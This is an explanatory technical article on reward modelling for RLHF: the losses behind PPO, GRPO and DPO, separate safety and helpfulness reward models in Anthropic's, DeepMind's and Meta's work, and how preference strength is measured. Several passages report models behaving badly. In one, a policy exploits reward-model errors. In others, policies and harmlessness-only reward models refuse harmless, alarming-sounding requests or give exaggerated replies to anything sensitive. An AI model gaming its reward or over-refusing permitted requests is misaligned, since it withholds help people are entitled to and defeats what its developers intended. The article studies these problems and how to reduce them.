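# Separate safety and helpfulness reward models, and preference margins, in language model training

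## Preference pairs, reward models and policy training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A reward model learns from these judgements to score answers, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Some developers refine this method by training separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, whose scores they must then combine. Another refinement, the preference margin, takes into account whether the judge found the better answer slightly better or much better, which the basic method ignores.

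Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic pipeline in three steps. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. Today this pipeline is part of a longer sequence called post-training, which also includes instruction tuning (imitation of good example answers) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. Lambert stresses that the learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, so developers have to restrain the optimisation.

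### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. A single annotation task can yield many pairs. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gives six to 36 pairs per prompt.

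A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs a single score. The data contain no target for that score. They record only which of two answers should have the higher one, so the developer needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in the first of these forms:

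$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives the second form. The probability of choosing A over B is therefore the sigmoid of the score difference.

The loss follows by maximum likelihood: training looks for the scores under which the choices that annotators made are most probable. If the pairs are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is a product of sigmoids, one per pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

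$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2.5 and the rejected one 1.5. The gap is 1, the predicted probability of the recorded choice is $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$.

| Reward gap | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the push to widen the gap |
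|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.047 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which equals one minus the predicted probability. Training therefore changes the model's parameters a lot for a pair it orders wrongly and very little for a pair with a gap of 3. The formula doesn't include how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen answer.

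Adding the same constant to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. The InstructGPT team set it by shifting the scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero. The unit is meaningful, because a gap of 1 always corresponds to predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the higher-scoring answer will be preferred. Developers can check these predictions against held-out choices, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident.

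Preference labels are noisy. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Bai and colleagues reported that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on average only about 63% of the time. A reward model that predicted every choice with near certainty would be fitting noise.

### How the score trains the policy

The policy is the language model that developers are training to produce high-reward answers. Most methods pursue some version of one objective:

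$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

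Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The two scores agreed at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples the scores from the reward model used in training were higher, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors. Even so, they used a very small KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$) and thought it might be unnecessary. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports a coefficient of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 for larger reward models on the reasoning that a better reward model is harder to exploit. These coefficients do not transfer easily between projects, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the range of the rewards, which differs between reward models.

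Rejection sampling is the simplest way to use the score. For each prompt, the developer samples several answers from the policy, scores them, and fine-tunes the policy on the best one. In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used only this method for the earlier rounds of training Meta's chat model and later added reinforcement learning. They sampled only from their largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the smaller ones on its best answers. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so an answer that wins by 0.1 is treated the same as one that wins by 5.

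Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the size of the score as well. The policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. The KL penalty then comes off that score: with $\beta = 0.05$, an answer that scores 2 but is $e^{10}$ times as probable under the policy as under the reference model earns $2 - 0.05 \times 10 = 1.5$. A further network, the value model, predicts how much reward to expect, and subtracting its prediction gives the advantage, which is positive for an answer better than expected and negative for a worse one. PPO raises or lowers the probability of the answer's tokens in proportion to the advantage, within limits. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set those limits by maximising

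$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\rho$ the probability of the token under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good token stops earning credit once its probability has risen by 20%, and a bad one once it has fallen by 20%. On seven simulated robotics tasks this setting reached an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Clipping limits the size of each update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the reference model, so RLHF systems commonly use both.

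Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the value model, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The clipped update is then much as in PPO, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, used groups of 64 answers. In its experiments, GRPO did better on two mathematics benchmarks than a form of rejection sampling that reinforced every correct answer equally. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to GRPO's graded rewards and penalties, though the test concerned mathematical correctness,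 not human preference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the KL-penalised objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form: the reference probability of each answer, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

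$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the remaining difference into the Bradley-Terry loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

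Each scaled log-ratio is an implicit reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6, relative to the reference model, the implicit reward gap is $0.1 \times (4+6) = 1$ and the loss is again 0.313. The formula has no explicit KL term because the reference model's probabilities in the denominators build the KL constraint into the loss. DPO also has no separate scoring step where two scores could be merged before policy training, so a developer who wants safety and helpfulness to count separately has to build that into the pairs or the loss.

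### What annotators judge

Which response in a pair counts as "better" depends on the instructions given to the people comparing them. In Anthropic's helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked a model for advice, a piece of writing or an answer, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In the safety task, Anthropic invited them to attack the model, for instance by seeking help with a bank robbery, and to pick the more harmful response. Anthropic then treated the other response as the better one. It mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

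Responses can be labeled for safety one at a time, without a comparison. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a prompt for an AI judge that reads a single response, considers questions such as "Does it aid in a dangerous or illegal act?", and answers yes or no to whether the response is harmful. Such labels can be used to train a classifier whose score is a probability of harm.

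Helpfulness and safety judgements of the same answer can conflict because they measure different things. Touvron and colleagues define helpfulness as how well an answer fulfils the request and provides the information sought. Detailed instructions for making a bomb can meet that definition very well and still be unsafe. If a prompt asks for them, a helpfulness annotator may prefer the instructions, while a safety annotator may prefer a flat refusal, which is safe but doesn't fulfil the request. With equal numbers of both labels on that pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal, so a single reward model would learn to give both answers the same reward.

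Developers who collect only one label for both helpfulness and safety have to tell labellers how to resolve conflicts between them. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The team acknowledged that it really cared about the evaluation criteria, and left the harder design decisions to later work.

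### Two precedents from 2022

Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately and merged them in training. Bai and colleagues' main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. Reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, so the labels conflicted systematically. A single reward model trained on the mixture still learned both, partly because the prompts differ, so a model can learn to favour refusals after a hostile request and full answers after an ordinary one. Larger reward models handled the mixture better and were less sensitive to its proportions. The annotation interface also recorded preference strength, but the researchers used it only to drop the weakest preferences and gave all remaining pairs equal weight.

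Many early versions of the policy gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. Refusing is easier to learn than helping well, and it already gets a high harmlessness score. They also blamed their data, because workers had picked the more harmful response at each turn and the conversations therefore rarely showed a thoughtful reply to a hostile request. As a partial remedy, they used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the balance between the two goals only indirectly.

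*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent that looks up evidence on the web. Two separate models score its replies. In one task, raters picked the best of several possible replies, and DeepMind trained a preference reward model on their choices. In another, a rater saw a single rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then marked whether it had. DeepMind used these marks to train a rule model that estimates the probability of a violation for each of 23 rules.

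Glaese and colleagues combined the scores in two ways. For reinforcement learning, they averaged the rule scores, normalised that average and the preference score separately because their ranges differed, and added them, along with small programmatic rewards for valid and concise replies. To choose among finished replies, they multiplied a sigmoid of the preference score, measured from its average, by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the reply follows each rule. The geometric mean softens the penalty for breaking a single rule, so one extra point of preference can nearly offset a near-certain violation. For example, a reply 1 point above the average preference score, with a 0.9 probability of following each of the 23 rules, scores $0.731 \times 0.9 = 0.66$. A reply 2 points above average, with a 0.01 probability of following one rule and 0.9 for each of the others, scores $0.881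 \times 0.740 = 0.65$.

In DeepMind's ablations, training on the preference reward alone made raters favour the agent's replies much more often but also raised its rate of rule-breaking. Adding the rule reward and adversarial conversations brought violations to their lowest level, and raters still clearly preferred the agent to the untrained baseline. The final system broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations. Protection was weaker for several rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice, for which the team had gathered less data. Glaese and colleagues suspected it was also weaker because many preference raters had never done the rule task and may have unknowingly picked replies that broke the rules.

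In 2023, Llama 2 used two separate reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Touvron and colleagues also added a margin to the reward-model loss, with a larger margin for pairs in which annotators had judged the chosen answer much better than the rejected one.

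## Why train separate reward models for safety and helpfulness

The case for training two reward models starts from the conflict between helpfulness and safety judgements. It has three premises and a conclusion:

- On some prompts, the more helpful answer is also the less safe one.
- A reward model trained on both kinds of judgement gets worse at each because of that conflict.
- Two reward models, each trained mainly on one kind of judgement, avoid the problem.
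- Developers should therefore train two.

Touvron and colleagues made this argument for Llama 2, but claimed only that the conflict "may confuse the reward model during training". They also pointed out that a single reward model has to learn both which of two answers is better and whether the prompt is hostile or ordinary.

The argument also depends on the benefit remaining after the two scores are combined. The policy trains on a single reward per answer, so developers with two scorers still have to decide how much each one counts. Llama 2 used a gate that selected one score or the other. With separate scorers, developers handle the conflict between safety and helpfulness in the combination rule instead of inside the reward model. They can see the tradeoff there and adjust it without retraining the scorers, which is a reason to have two even if one would be just as accurate.

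### How often the goals conflict

Llama 2's two reward models sometimes gave the same answer very different scores on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer about running a Ponzi scheme scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety, while a refusal to help with a car sale scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. Touvron and colleagues plotted both scores for the answers in their safety test set and also found safe answers with low helpfulness scores and unsafe answers with high ones. This is good evidence that the two models measure different things, but it doesn't show whether a single model would have ranked the answers badly.

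Safety and helpfulness seem to conflict little on most prompts. Meta fine-tuned six versions of Llama 2 on about 900,000 helpfulness examples, adding a different share of about 100,000 safety examples to each, from none to all. As the safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level, perhaps because there was so much helpfulness data. Even the version trained on all the safety data wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test set. It refused much more often on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The conflict occurs mainly on prompts like these, where a model has trouble telling whether the request is harmful.

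How much the conflict between safety and helpfulness harms a single reward model depends on how it appears in the data. If the same pair of responses has opposite labels for safety and helpfulness, even a larger model can't fit both. But Meta, like Anthropic before it, collected the two kinds of label in separate tasks with different prompts, which a single model can learn to tell apart. In that case the difficulty comes from limited capacity and data, and may shrink as models improve.

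### How Meta trained its two models

In both annotation tasks, people wrote a prompt, compared two answers from different versions of the model, and said how strongly they preferred the one they chose. Safety annotators had extra instructions to write prompts meant to provoke a harmful answer, combining a risk category such as criminal activity with a style of attack such as role play, and to pick the safer answer under Meta's guidelines. According to Touvron and colleagues, separating the two tasks let them give annotators more specific guidance. A developer could get the same benefit by collecting the labels separately and then training one reward model on all of them, as Anthropic did in 2022.

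Safety annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 18% of the safety pairs the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one unsafe, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Meta left out every pair with an unsafe chosen answer and a safe rejected one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer answer. Removing these conflicts between preference and safety label made the safety data more consistent than the annotators' raw choices.

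Each reward model started from a checkpoint of the chat model, so that it would know what the chat model knows. A reward model that knew less might reward invented facts. The two then trained on different mixtures:

- **Helpfulness model:** all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus data drawn in equal parts from Meta's safety comparisons and from open-source datasets.
- **Safety model:** all of Meta's safety comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, mixed 90/10 with helpfulness comparisons from Meta and open-source datasets.

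The 10% of helpfulness data especially improved the safety model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe, probably because annotators choose between two safe answers mostly on quality, which the model can learn from helpfulness comparisons. Such pairs make up almost half of the safety data, so a model that had learned only to detect unsafe answers would have little basis for ranking many of the pairs it is tested on.

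Llama 2's reward models are therefore separate only in emphasis. Both trained on both kinds of judgement, in different proportions.

### How accurate the two models were

Touvron and colleagues measured how often each model gave the chosen answer the higher score. Guessing would get 50%.

| Test set | Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
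|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta safety | Safety | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Meta safety | Helpfulness | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta helpfulness | Safety | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Meta helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

Each reward model did best on its own test, but the helpfulness model led by 7.0 points on helpfulness, while the safety model led by only 1.7 points on safety. For comparison, GPT-4, asked to choose the better answer, scored 58.6% on the helpfulness test and 58.1% on the safety test.

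The safety model's lead over the helpfulness model is larger on clear cases than on average. Where annotators had found one answer significantly better, the safety model ordered 5.7% of the safety pairs wrongly and the helpfulness model 10.1%. Near-ties lower both models' average accuracy, and annotators also agree less on those pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model, which would make the safety model's advantage more important than its average lead of 1.7 points suggests.

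Part of the lead came from an additional loss, though. A ranking loss fixes only the gaps between scores, so nothing in it puts unsafe answers below any particular value. Meta added an auxiliary safety loss that trained the safety model to separate safe from unsafe answers using the annotators' safety labels. With a score of 0.5 as the threshold, the share of unsafe answers that the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Accuracy on pairs also rose slightly:

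| Safety model | All pairs | Safe chosen, unsafe rejected | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without auxiliary loss | 63.7 | 93.0 | 56.0 | 59.5 | 73.0 |
| With auxiliary loss | 64.5 | 94.3 | 56.9 | 59.9 | 90.4 |

Without the auxiliary loss, the safety model would have beaten the helpfulness model on Meta's safety test by 0.9 points instead of 1.7.

The improved detection of unsafe answers supports a separate safety score more strongly than the ranking accuracy does. A fixed threshold makes sense for a score that measures only safety. If the score also measured quality, a dull but harmless answer about cooking would have to stay above the threshold while a fluent, detailed and dangerous answer fell below it. A model could learn this, but it would have to give quality much less weight than safety near the threshold.

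The helpfulness model was the better general scorer, averaging 70.6% across six test sets against 64.3% for the safety model. On Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons it scored 72.0%, while the safety model scored 55.4%, not far above chance. The safety model scored higher only on Meta's safety test and on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons (74.7% to 71.0%). The average favours the helpfulness model because four of the six sets measure helpfulness or general quality, but it still shows how much accuracy a developer would lose by relying on the safety model alone.

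Touvron and colleagues don't report results for a single reward model trained jointly on all the data, so the accuracy figures can't show that separation helped. The closest substitute is the helpfulness model, whose training data included Meta's safety comparisons. Using it for everything, instead of using separate models, would lower accuracy by 1.7 points on the safety test and not at all on the helpfulness test. A joint model trained with a larger share of safety data and the auxiliary loss might have lost less accuracy. For Llama 3, Meta went back to a single reward model.

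### What happens inside a model trained on both

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared separate reward models with combined ones. Llama 2 lacks this comparison, though their models were much smaller. They took six language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. From each they trained one reward model on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data, one on the harmlessness part and one on both. They did this with three random seeds and tested the resulting 54 reward models on tasks from three public benchmarks.

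Averaging the accuracies they report, and setting apart the two tasks in which the right choice is to answer an alarming but harmless request, gives the following:

| Training data | Six other harmlessness tasks | Two tasks where answering is right | 17 helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 91.5 | 8.7 | 43.9 |
| Helpfulness only | 10.2 | 91.5 | 51.3 |
| Both | 60.5 | 60.9 | 50.4 |

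Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that training on both goals causes interference, because the mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. The first column supports this conclusion, with the mixed models 31 points behind the harmlessness-only models, but on helpfulness tasks the difference was less than one point.

The middle column complicates the conclusion, because the harmlessness-only models scored so well on the other harmlessness tasks largely by preferring refusals almost everywhere. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound alarming, they were right on 98.7% of the prompts that call for a refusal but only 5.8% of those that call for an answer. The helpfulness-only models had the opposite problem, scoring 11.5% and 91.4%. The mixed models scored 86.1% and 63.9%, so only they could distinguish the two kinds of prompt to any useful degree.

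Using two scorers may not avoid the conflict between safety and helpfulness if one nearly always favours refusing and the other nearly always favours answering. The rule that combines their scores then has to identify which prompts are dangerous, and neither score provides that information. Mixing some helpfulness data into the safety model's training data, as Meta did, is one way to avoid such a one-sided scorer.

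With SmolLM2, the advantage of separate reward models shrank as the models got larger. On held-out comparisons of the kind each model had trained on, the smallest mixed model was about 6 points less accurate than the specialised models of the same size. The gap was about 4 points for the middle size and about 1 point for the largest. This fits Anthropic's 2022 finding that larger reward models handled the mixture better. But GPT-2 showed no such trend. Its largest version had a gap of about 6 points, and its accuracy varied a lot between training runs. Neither pattern can safely be extended to reward models with tens of billions of parameters, such as Llama 2's largest.

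Tanwar and Atanasova also took the test items that at least one specialised model got right and calculated the share that the mixed model got right too, which they call behavioural retention. It averaged 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. Retention was above 80% for ordinary instruction-following and for several refusal tests, but around 25% for tests designed to catch answers that only look helpful. These figures probably overstate the harm done by mixing. Two models that nearly always disagree will between them get almost every item right, and no real system, including one with two reward models, can match that without a way to tell which model is right on each item.

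Their analysis of the networks' internals gives more direct evidence that features serving one goal tend to interfere with the other. They selected the 10% of neurons most active on helpfulness data in the helpfulness-only models, and did the same for harmlessness. Setting the selected neurons to zero in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, doing the same lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

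About half of the selected neurons were the same for both goals, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random in the same layers. In the mixed models, switching off the shared neurons lowered scores by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons linked to only one goal lowered scores by little more than a point at most.

To test whether the shared neurons do the same job for both goals, Tanwar and Atanasova copied those neurons' activations from each specialised model into the mixed one. They scored each task +1 if the two transplants moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks the average was −0.50, compared with 0.375 for randomly chosen neurons, so the two sets of activations usually had opposite effects. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, compared with 0.09 for random neurons,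 which indicates little conflict. The harmlessness result rests on only eight tasks, but it is consistent with the accuracy results, where nearly all of the loss from mixing was on harmlessness.

In these small models, training on both kinds of judgement made a reward model worse at recognising what to refuse. But Tanwar and Atanasova didn't combine the two specialised scores or train a policy on the result, so their experiment doesn't show whether two reward models would work better in practice than one.

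### Several scores from one model

A single model can also produce several scores. It processes the answer once, and small output layers called heads turn its internal representation into separate ratings for qualities such as safety and correctness. This takes much less compute than running two full reward models, and the developer can still use a rule to combine the ratings.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built such a model, ArmoRM, with 19 heads, in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They started from an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters, which its developers had trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a linear layer on top to predict numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. These ratings distinguished a pair of answers rated 5 and 1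 from a pair rated 3 and 2, which plain preference labels do not.

A second, smaller network reads the prompt and decides how much each rating counts:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

Here $g_k(x)$ is the weight of the $k$-th rating for prompt $x$, and $r'_k$ is that rating after a correction for length. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so without the correction any weighted average of them would have favoured long answers. The mixing network learns its weights from preference pairs, again with the Bradley-Terry loss.

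Llama 2's two examples illustrate the effect of the weights in a hypothetical network with just two heads. With made-up weights of 0.9 on safety and 0.1 on helpfulness, the Ponzi answer scores $0.9 \times 0.21 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.29$. Reversing the weights raises its score to 0.90 and lowers the car-sale refusal's score from 0.88 to 0.28. The network has to set the weights from the prompt alone, so it must detect that the Ponzi request calls for a high weight on safety.

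ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether reward models prefer the better answer in each pair, compared with 83.6 for the model it started from. Its safety score rose from 87.8 to 92.2 and its reasoning score from 86.4 to 97.3, but its score on ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The gains come from both the new design and additional training data, since Wang and colleagues used ratings from eight datasets and preference pairs from ten. Still, a simple linear layer could extract a usable safety rating from a model trained to give one overall score, so the earlier training hadn't erased the information needed to judge safety separately.

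Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, tested how much the mixing network itself contributes. Their model has ten heads, each for a safety rule such as avoiding discrimination, and no head for helpfulness. Another language model rated about 70,000 pairs of answers against the rules to provide the training data. Their method, ENCORE, needs no mixing network. It gives each rule a fixed weight that depends on how widely its ratings are spread, as measured by their entropy $H_k$:

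$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

With the default $\tau = 2$, two rules whose ratings have entropies of 1 and 2 get weights of 0.62 and 0.38, so the rule with more concentrated ratings gets more weight.

Li and colleagues made this choice because rules with more evenly spread ratings were worse at predicting which answer people preferred, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96 on the datasets they used. They also offer a proof, but it assumes that a rule with maximum entropy is no better than guessing, which doesn't follow from the definition of entropy. A rule could spread its ratings evenly from worst to best and rank every answer correctly. Also, a rule that gave every answer the same rating would have zero entropy and receive the largest weight. The method therefore depends on the observed correlation holding for new rules and new raters.

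Li and colleagues compared several ways of weighting the heads on RewardBench's safety tasks:

| Method | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule chosen at random (average) | 76.4 |
| Single score, Bradley-Terry loss, same starting model | 82.7 |
| Ten heads, equal weights | 85.5 |
| Ten heads, learned mixing network | 86.0 |
| Ten heads, entropy weights (ENCORE) | 88.5 |

Using several heads with equal weights gained 2.8 points over a single score, and learning the weights added only another 0.5, so most of the benefit came from rating the rules separately. Much of the gain over the single score came from harmless prompts that sound alarming, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.4% with equal weights. ENCORE got about 22 more of the 740 safety pairs right than equal weights did, and 17 of those came from one set of 136 prompts.

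### A safety scorer that reads the policy

All of these models learn one fixed idea of safety during training, so a developer whose rules change, or who serves customers with different rules, would have to retrain them. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, by Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), presents the Configurable Safety Reward Model (CSRM), which instead takes the safety policy as part of its input. Given the conversation, the answer and a written list of what is forbidden, CSRM estimates whether the answer is safe under that list. InternLM2's developers had already conditioned a single reward model on written instructions.

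CSRM's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "safe" divided by the probability it gives to "unsafe". An answer with a 90% chance of being safe scores $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$, and one with a 40% chance scores −0.41. Jiang and colleagues trained the model, which has 8 billion parameters, on two kinds of synthetic variation in the policies:

- **New categories.** A language model wrote one extra rule that the answer would break and one that it would not. Adding or removing rules changed the correct label while the conversation stayed the same.
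- **Different strictness.** A language model wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule. The reward model learned to give an answer a higher safety score under the lenient version, using a Bradley-Terry loss with a margin.

The rewritten rules weren't always stricter or more lenient as intended, so Jiang and colleagues kept a pair only if a statistical test showed, with 95% confidence, that the strict version flagged more than 95% of what the lenient one flagged. They checked 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85.

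On CoSApien, a test with unfamiliar safety policies, CSRM had an F1 score of 94.6%, compared with 84.0% for Meta's LlamaGuard 3 classifier. F1 balances missed violations against false alarms. Without the new-category training, CSRM's score fell to 81.5%, so that training accounts for the improvement. Training on strictness mattered more for ranking. On one test of strict and lenient rules, accuracy was 76.2% with the strictness pairs and 58.3% when the researchers also removed those pairs, although they had built the test pairs with the same procedure as the training pairs.

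CSRM doesn't follow the written policy completely. Under the full policy, it marked 84.3% of answers that broke one particular rule as unsafe. Deleting the rule lowered that figure by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it by 70.8 points. A developer who wants to allow something has to state that in the policy, because the model otherwise relies on what it learned in training.

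Jiang and colleagues also used CSRM to train language models, alongside a separate helpfulness model. They multiplied the two models' scores to get the reward, so CSRM replaced only the safety scorer in a two-model system. They compared it with two other safety scorers, LlamaGuard 3 and an ordinary instruction-following model, Llama 3.1 8B, under five safety policies and two training methods. CSRM gave the best combined result for safety and helpfulness every time.

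With online reinforcement learning, CSRM's advantage over Llama 3.1 came from helpfulness. Under all five policies, the model trained with CSRM was more helpful but less safe than the one trained with Llama 3.1. Under a policy written for an Arab publisher, for example, training with CSRM gave a helpfulness rating of 4.75 and a safety rating of 0.77, compared with 3.80 and 0.92 for Llama 3.1. A developer who cares most about preventing violations could reasonably prefer Llama 3.1, the stricter scorer.

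## How the strength of a preference is measured

Llama 2's margins depended on annotators' reports of how much better the chosen answer was. Such a report can reflect the size of the difference, the annotator's certainty, or the likelihood that other people would make the same choice. These often go together, but not always:

| Pair of answers | Size of the difference | Certainty of each annotator | Agreement between annotators |
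|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer with and without a spelling mistake | Small | High | High |
| A right and a wrong dose of a medicine, judged by people who can't check it | Large | Low | Low |
| Blunt and gentle feedback on a poem | Large | High | Low |

Plain choices can't separate size from certainty. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, show why with a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the noise in people's judgements, $q$, varies from prompt to prompt:

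$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{q}\right)$$

Suppose a spelling mistake lowers an answer's quality by 0.3 and the noise is 0.1, while a serious factual error lowers it by 3 and the noise is 1. The ratio of the drop in quality to the noise is 3 in both cases, so 95% of choices favour the better answer in each, and we can infer only this ratio from the choices. The standard loss sets $q = 1$ everywhere, so it would push a reward model towards a gap of 3 for both pairs and penalise the spelling mistake as much as the factual error.

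Disagreement is also ambiguous, because it can reflect either lasting differences between people or guessing. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares how often two people disagree about a pair with how often one person changes their answer when asked again. The first rate minus the second equals $\tau/2$, where $\tau$ measures lasting differences between people. If half the annotators always choose A and half always choose B, two people disagree half the time, one person never changes their answer, and $\tau = 1$. If everyone guesses, both rates are 50% and $\tau = 0$. With only one label from each annotator, the two cases can't be distinguished.

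*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want language models to use memory, includes a small test of whether people repeat strong preferences more consistently than weak ones. Participants judged 75 comparisons twice and preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance. Some weak preferences may not exist until people are asked. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators sometimes give an answer without having an underlying preference, and a forced choice records that answer like any other.

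### Scales for human annotators

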